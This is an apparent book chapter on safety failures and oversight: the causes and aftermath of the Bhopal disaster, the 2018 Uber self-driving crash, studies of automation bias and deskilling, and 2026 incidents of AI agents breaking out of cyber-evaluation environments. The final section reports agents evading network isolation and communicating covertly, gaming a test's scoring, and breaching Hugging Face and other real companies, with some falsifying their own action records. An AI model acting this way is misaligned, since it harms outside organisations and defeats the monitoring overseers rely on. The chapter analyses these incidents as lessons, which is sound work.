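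*Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* notes that Union Carbide had only limited access to documents and staff during its first investigation. Kalelkar presented his theory more than three years after the accident, while the company was defending itself in court. The Indian government's investigators also had a stake in the outcome, because the government was suing the company.

The other two theories have less support. One is that water and other contaminants seeped into the tank over several weeks. The other is that a worker who was trying to pressurise the tank with nitrogen connected a water hose by mistake. The water and nitrogen lines had different colours, labels and nozzle sizes, which counts against a mistaken connection, but Macleod points out that about 150,000 British drivers put the wrong fuel in their cars every year despite similar precautions. Such a mistake would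 also explain the hose and the missing gauge without sabotage.

Nobody preserved the evidence and interviewed the witnesses for a thorough independent inquiry straight after the accident, and Macleod thinks it is now too late to be certain of the cause. The pipe-washing theory has the advantage of relying on work known to have taken place that evening, but the objection about water pressure is serious.

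### Whether the answer matters

Whether the water got in by accident or sabotage matters for deciding who was to blame and for keeping water out of the tank, since slip blinds would not stop a saboteur. Refrigeration, alarms and scrubbers would have been useful in either case because they respond to the state of the tank. This counts against Union Carbide's 1985 argument that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts.

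Sabotage might still have overwhelmed the safeguards. JPT suggests that they were probably adequate for ordinary mishaps but perhaps not for so much water at once. The scrubber, at least, was too small for the release that followed. This is an argument for storing less MIC, because a tank holding 5 tonnes could not have released more than that, whoever let the water in.

The safeguards also depended on one another more than their number suggests. At a press conference in March 1985, Union Carbide's director of health and safety listed seven: refrigeration, the temperature alarm, daily sampling, pipes for reprocessing or destroying contaminated MIC, the spare tank, the scrubber and the flare. Suppose that each of them fails one time in ten, independently of the rest. The chance that all seven fail together is then

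(1/10)⁷ = 1 in 10 million

*Rethinking Bhopal* explains why this calculation would be wrong. The refrigeration unit needed the circulation pump. The temperature alarm was useful only while the refrigeration was working, because otherwise it rang all the time. The same pump also moved MIC to the spare tank or back for reprocessing. If the pump failed, four of the seven safeguards were lost at once, and the chance that the other three also failed was

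(1/10)³ = 1 in 1,000

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared weakness disables several safeguards or systems at once. The pumps at Bhopal failed several times a year. Bloch also judges that the remaining safeguards offered almost no protection, and calculates an expected rate of about one release in the plant's first ten years. He made this estimate long after the accident, using a method introduced in 2001, so it does not show what the designers could have calculated. But the plant's own diagrams showed the dependence on one pump.

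According to JPT, different people also seem to have disabled the safeguards at different times, and perhaps nobody knew that all of them were out of action. Someone may reasonably switch off one safeguard and rely on the others, but only if the others are working.

### Counting the dead and injured

The first official counts almost certainly missed many deaths. The coroner's office could not issue death certificates for everyone who died, and families buried or cremated many bodies before officials registered them. Nobody knew how many people had lived in the shanty town, so nobody could work out how many were missing.

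Shrivastava puts the deaths at more than 2,000 by the next morning and another 1,500 in the following months. IChemE gives an official toll of 2,153, which it treats as a minimum, and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000. Later official figures are higher. Pateria's Hindi news report *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (2026) repeats the figure of 5,295 that the government gave the Supreme Court in 2010, and IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy 42nd anniversary* (2026) says officials have recorded at least 5,479 deaths. Neither report explains how officials reached the figure. Survivors' organisations put the total at more than 25,000.

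Estimates of the number of injured rely mainly on medical records and compensation claims. By early 1993, people had filed 630,000 claims, and medical records supported 350,000 of them. Neither number is a reliable count of the injured, because some victims had no records and some claimants may not have been exposed. Many residents were already poor and malnourished before the accident and had symptoms like those the gas caused. Without earlier data on their health, doctors found it hard to tell which illnesses were new. The government also withheld some of its medical studies from full publication for several years because it wanted to use them in court.

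### The settlement and the convictions

The 1989 settlement was $470 million, while estimates of what the victims needed had ranged from $600 million to $1.2 billion. Divided equally among the 350,000 claims supported by medical records, it would have come to about $1,340 each. According to Macleod, families actually received about 100,000 rupees ($3,000) for a certified death, and people with a proven injury received about 30,000 rupees.

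Getting the money to the right people was difficult. From 1991, the government made monthly payments to everyone living in 37 of the city's wards, including people who had moved there after the accident. It deducted these payments from the final awards. Victims needed documents to prove their claims, and much of the compensation went on legal and medical fees and interest on loans. Officials were still settling claims in 2004. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request for more money.

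The settlement had also suspended all criminal charges. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the amount but allowed prosecutions to resume. The Bhopal court then sought to extradite Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's former chief executive. He died in the United States in 2014 without standing trial.

In June 2010, the Bhopal court convicted eight former executives of the Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. One had already died, and the other seven received the maximum sentence of two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees, or about $2,100. The court released them on bail immediately, and they appealed.

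Those appeals were still pending in December 2026. The previous month, the state's High Court had rejected an attempt by some defendants to have alleged errors in the charges decided separately. Amar Ujala's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी* (2026) reports that the judge told the Bhopal court to finish the appeals within 30 days if possible. Two defendants then filed new applications there, which the court considered on 1 December. According to Pateria, only three of the convicted men are still alive, and none of the accused has gone to prison in 42 years.

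### The site and its waste

The settlement did not provide for cleaning up the site. After Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary changed owners, its successor returned the land to the state government in 1998. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide itself in 2001. Survivors' groups want the Indian authorities to pursue both companies for the cost of the pollution.

In January 2025, the state moved 337 tonnes of hazardous waste from the factory to a disposal facility at Pithampur, in Dhar district. The facility had burned it all by June. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reports that about 900 tonnes of ash remain. The ash probably weighs more than the waste because the facility added other materials during burning.

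Reports differ on where the ash is now. In October 2025 the High Court stopped the state from burying it at a site 500 metres from homes, but later withdrew the order. ETV Bharat reported in Hindi in April 2026 that the state had told the court it had finished burying the ash. In December 2026, Free Press Journal still described the ash as in storage.

Campaigners say the ash contains high levels of mercury, but according to an official report in 2025, tests detected none. In September 2026, the state's pollution control board told the High Court that the ash was within permitted limits. The judges refused to rely on a spoken assurance and demanded a written report (ETV Bharat, *Madhya Pradesh HC Directs Pollution Board To Submit Report On Ash*, 2026). The board has since submitted one, but the case was still pending in early December.

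Burning the waste did not clean the soil or groundwater around the factory. Campaigners have told the High Court that people in several nearby wards still receive contaminated water.

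## The Uber test-car death and the evidence on human supervision

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

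The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the timing of the crash to a fraction of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from where it had been and where objects of that class usually go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It had no usual path for objects classified as "other", so it treated them as standing still.

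Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and started again, as if the object had only just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
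| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but the software holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
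| 0.02 | 39 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors followed Herzberg for more than five seconds, long enough to show that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have revealed her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its predictions did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if it had classified her correctly, it could have predicted her path only by keeping that classification long enough to track her movement.

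Uber could have anticipated that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. Uber had programmed the car to do nothing for the first second of an emergency because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

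After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a crash. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The delay is the best-known part of this design, but the limits on braking mattered at least as much. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. To reach the permitted maximum, it needed

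7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

and only 1.2 seconds remained when it recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within these limits from the first moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 30 and 35.

The car itself could brake much harder. Police tests put its average deceleration on that road at about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Herzberg was then about 73 feet away. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet, which would take about half a second, to get clear of the car.

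The Volvo had a factory-installed system that warned the driver of a collision and braked automatically if the driver did not respond. The system shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided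 the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber fixed the incompatibility before it resumed testing in December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, and looked up with about a second left.

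Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

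The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The street was lit, and nothing blocked the view. In a police test at the same time of night, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

### What Uber had decided

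Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, with a tablet for the notes. Uber said the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. But operators now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside them to notice a hazard or see them using a phone. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people in each car.

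With one person in the car, the camera was Uber's main way to find out whether operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so it knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

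Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Macrae adds that the division could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests, and that staff with a safety concern had no power to halt testing. He also cites reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, but these come from journalists rather than the NTSB and are less certain than the rest.

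Arizona did little to check Uber's testing and did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Macrae writes that after California revoked Uber's licences, the company chose Arizona partly for its light regulation.

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. It also limited the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph.

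### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

The prosecutor in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Her letter, barely a page long, did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

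Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* records that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

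*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. A valve had stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but says that the focus on those mistakes drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators.

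Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge this way. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants judged crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both had made errors, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human.

Vasquez is a weaker example than the operators at Three Mile Island. They were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, whereas she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. She had been trained for this situation, and she was breaking a rule that had got other operators fired. The rule would seem to have little purpose if an operator in that position bore no responsibility. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but its investigation did not protect the technology. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing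 causes and spent much of its report on them.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which applies the idea of a crumple zone to military teams, allows that an operator may be partly blameworthy and still could not have caused the harm without the technology. That seems the best reading of the Tempe crash. Vasquez was at fault, and the crumple-zone idea is more useful for describing the legal outcome than for judging her fault. Of all the people whose decisions led to the crash, only the lowest-ranking was convicted of a crime. Convicting her also did nothing to change the working arrangements she shared with the 253 other operators Uber employed in Tempe.

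### Bainbridge and the job left to the human

It is a separate question whether anyone could have done Vasquez's job well for months on end. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is so difficult in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including the ones they could not work out how to automate.
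2. One of these leftover tasks is to monitor the machine. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. Another is to take over when the machine cannot cope. Such situations are unusual, so they call for more skill than normal operation does. Yet skills fade without practice, and the machine now gets the practice.
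4. If designers chose the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, then a person cannot reliably check those decisions as the machine makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most operator training. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a while on each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted the machine to shut itself down safely when a failure leaves no time for a human to respond.

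Uber did the opposite on this last point by making the car wait for a person. Its operators could also drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break, nine times Bainbridge's half hour.

The NTSB took a similar view of human monitoring, calling people "very poor at this task". It described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring that tends to follow when a machine seldom fails. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she had put her phone in the console before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. Without recordings of her earlier shifts, nobody can tell whether she had gradually learned to trust the car or had never watched the road very carefully.

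Complacency does not mean that better automation makes things worse. The number of failures that get past a supervisor is

failures × share that the supervisor misses

Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor misses 20 per cent of the failures, so 20 get through. An improved version fails only 10 times a year, but the supervisor pays less attention and misses 60 per cent, so 6 get through. The machine fails a tenth as often, but the whole system is only about three times safer. A company that assumes its supervisors are as alert as before will overestimate the system's safety.

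### Doctors given wrong advice

In earlier cases, such as that of the Therac-25 operators who pressed "P" after unexplained errors, overtrust can be identified only in hindsight. Experiments can measure overtrust because researchers know which advice is wrong and can compare people who received it with people who did not.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

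The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure includes the three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the second group's score by about 28 points on the other cases.

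The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. It is mainly useful for showing that training in AI did not protect them from errors in the AI's advice.

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

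| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which doctors would catch a mistake. The very experienced group caught bad suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still misread more than half of the X-rays that came with them. That group had only five radiologists, so the exact figure is uncertain.

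In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product. Doctors who met an error once in several hundred cases might be even less likely to notice it. But they would also have a patient in front of them and more at stake, which could make them more careful.

### Losing the skill

If experience helps people catch errors, Bainbridge's point about fading skills becomes more serious. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this point in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it.

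The researchers compared these unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. All 19 doctors in the study were highly experienced.

A fall of six points in so short a time would be alarming if the AI caused it. But the study was observational, and something else, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot adenomas or had just got used to the machine's prompts, which would be easier to reverse.

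### Too much to check

Supervisors can also fail because they don't have time to check everything. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes this problem.

A reviewer who needs ten minutes to check a piece of work properly can check 36 pieces in a six-hour day. If a machine produces 180 a day, she can either spend two minutes on each or check one in five properly and let the rest through. Checking one in five lets through at least four out of five serious errors. Spending two minutes on each might catch more or fewer, depending on how many of the errors are visible in that time. In both cases the company can still say that a human reviews the machine's work.

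Checking a sample works well for some problems. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe and 16 supervisors. If every car ran for an eight-hour shift, the cameras would have recorded 320 hours of video, or 20 hours for each supervisor to watch. Three minutes from each car would have totaled two hours, or less than eight minutes per supervisor. On the night of the crash, almost any three minutes of Vasquez's recording would have shown her looking away from the road.

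Sampling can find a habit like this because it happens all the time, but it is much less likely to find a failure that happens once in 50,000 trips, such as a car not recognising a particular woman with a bicycle. For rare failures, either a supervisor has to be watching at the right moment or the machine has to be safe without one.

### How to reduce overtrust

People can learn to rely on machines less, or at least more selectively. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to break the habit of accepting whatever a computer suggests. They asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

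With these small obstacles, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were just shown an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Explanations can also reduce overreliance if they make the AI's advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that made mistakes. In hard mazes, participants relied less on wrong answers if the AI highlighted its route, because they could see where it went through a wall. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes. Participants also checked more carefully when they could earn more for a correct answer. These results suggest that overtrust is partly a choice about how much effort to spend on checking, and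 that designers can influence it by making errors quicker to find.

Another method follows Bainbridge's suggestion about practice. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people monitored an automated system in a flight simulation. Those who briefly took the task back in the middle of the session were better at noticing failures after the automation resumed.

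General warnings to distrust a machine are not enough, because a supervisor has to know when to doubt it. The operators at Bhopal distrusted their gauges and apparently dismissed a pressure reading that was probably correct.

In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overtrust. A company that chose its design by user preference would probably drop the obstacles, much as AECL stopped requiring operators to retype settings on the Therac-25 after they complained.

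## The 2026 breaches by AI agents under test

Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg during a test on a public road. The 2026 breaches also happened during tests, but most of those tests were meant to be isolated from the outside world. Several companies were measuring how well their AI agents could attack computer systems. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agents were meant to attack practice targets, but some broke into the systems of real organisations.

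The largest case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from the technical report it published on 26 August.

### A test with most safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent must break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what protection it needs before release.

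For this purpose, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. Testing without filters shows more accurately what a model can do, but it leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main safeguard. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that stored software packages. The agents got out of the test environment through this service.

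Some of the tasks were also impossible without cheating, because the weakness the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited.

### Two months of warnings

By OpenAI's own account, similar behaviour had begun in May.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents with tasks they could not complete looked for ways round the network limits and left notes for other agents | No response reported |
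| 26 May | Reached the internet; some used exposed login details of Hugging Face users | One team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | In an ExploitGym run, took administrator control of the package service | An alert led staff to the run, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
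| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Unaware |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The staff on call had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and knew that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. They did not yet know that the agents had administrator control, which responders discovered on 5 July. But the agents were supposed to be isolated and plainly were not, and stopping the run would have caused OpenAI little more than a delay.

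Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. That defense is partly fair, because nobody outside the company knows how many other alerts its staff handled that month or how many were false alarms.

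OpenAI may have failed to put its own observations together, much as AECL failed to connect the reports from its clinics. One team saw the agents' messages in May, and the staff on call saw them in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp their significance in early July. Another possible explanation is *normalisation of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a known irregularity because nothing bad has yet followed from it. This fits the timeline, since agents had been passing messages for weeks without any known harm. But it requires the same people to keep seeing the irregularity, and different people may have seen the messages each time.

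The repairs of 5 and 6 July were also narrow. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and removed the password they had shared, but it kept the package service. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart, through a previously unknown weakness. The rebuild also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained its internal research model, which did most of the damage, during the weeks when the first message board was active. Serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced this model.

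OpenAI attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own timeline makes that description hard to accept, because all three had already occurred together in May, and agents had reached the internet then too.

### Who found the breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that the company did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

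Its investigators needed AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters blocked their requests to the commercial models they tried first, because the filters could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker. The investigators instead ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for its attacking agents.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a separate alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems led the company to discover their role in the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had come across OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

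The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the team did discover activity internally, but only six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after the victim had made it public.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main check on OpenAI's account. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. One agent came to coordinate much of the work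 and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

OpenAI wrote in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

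The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, whereas the NTSB spent 20 months investigating the crash in Tempe. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs from the investigation. The report's account of the decision of 27 June therefore relies entirely on what OpenAI said about it.

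The records had weaknesses too. At ten seconds per message, a person would need almost 200 hours to read them all, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, although METR found only small trials of the technique.

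Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' logs, and why it had not let the investigators use the internal model. METR, which had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board, attributes the gap partly to automatic resets of the agents' workspaces. OpenAI told METR that it had also barred its own researchers from using the model. Both explanations are reasonable, but an investigator with legal powers would not have had to rely on the company for them.

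METR also writes that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led a competitor, Anthropic, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests came from Irregular, a contractor that builds practice environments for AI companies. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a word that leaves open who made the mistake.

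The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose login details it then used. The model had considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was a simulation.
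- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also calls the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. This is plausible for the runs in which the model believed everything was part of an exercise, but less plausible for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic has a stake in this question, and it was still arranging for METR to review the evidence when it published its account.

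The incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose that a reviewer had checked a random share *s* of the runs. The chance of seeing at least one of the six was

1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

For a sample of 1,000 runs, this chance is about 4 per cent. The reviewer would have needed to check about 55,000 runs to raise it to 95 per cent.

Looking for the hazard would have been far easier than looking for accidents, because the open internet connection was there whether or not a model misused it. Someone could have found it by trying to load a web page from the test machines. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand could have prevented the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three incidents by the next day. The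 two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

### One contractor, several companies

Clients other than Anthropic were also affected. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular had also let OpenAI models reach the internet, in an incident unrelated to Hugging Face. Meta reported that its model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Google model also caused a breach during a test with Irregular.

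In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson for the contractor describes the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". A model from each company attacked a real organisation that shared its name with a fictional target. The companies may have been using the same exercise, though none has confirmed it.

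If the spokesperson is right, this was a common-cause failure, with one weakness disabling the isolation of several companies' tests. A simple example shows what sharing a contractor changes. Suppose that any contractor has a 1 in 20 chance of leaving its environment open. If three companies use separate contractors that make mistakes independently, the chance that all three are exposed is

(1/20)³ = 1 in 8,000

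If the three companies share one contractor, the chance that all of them are exposed is 1 in 20. The average number of exposed companies is 3 × 1/20, or 0.15, whether or not they share a contractor. Sharing one does not make a mistake more likely for any one company, and a specialist may well make fewer mistakes than the company would, but a mistake by a shared contractor exposes all three.

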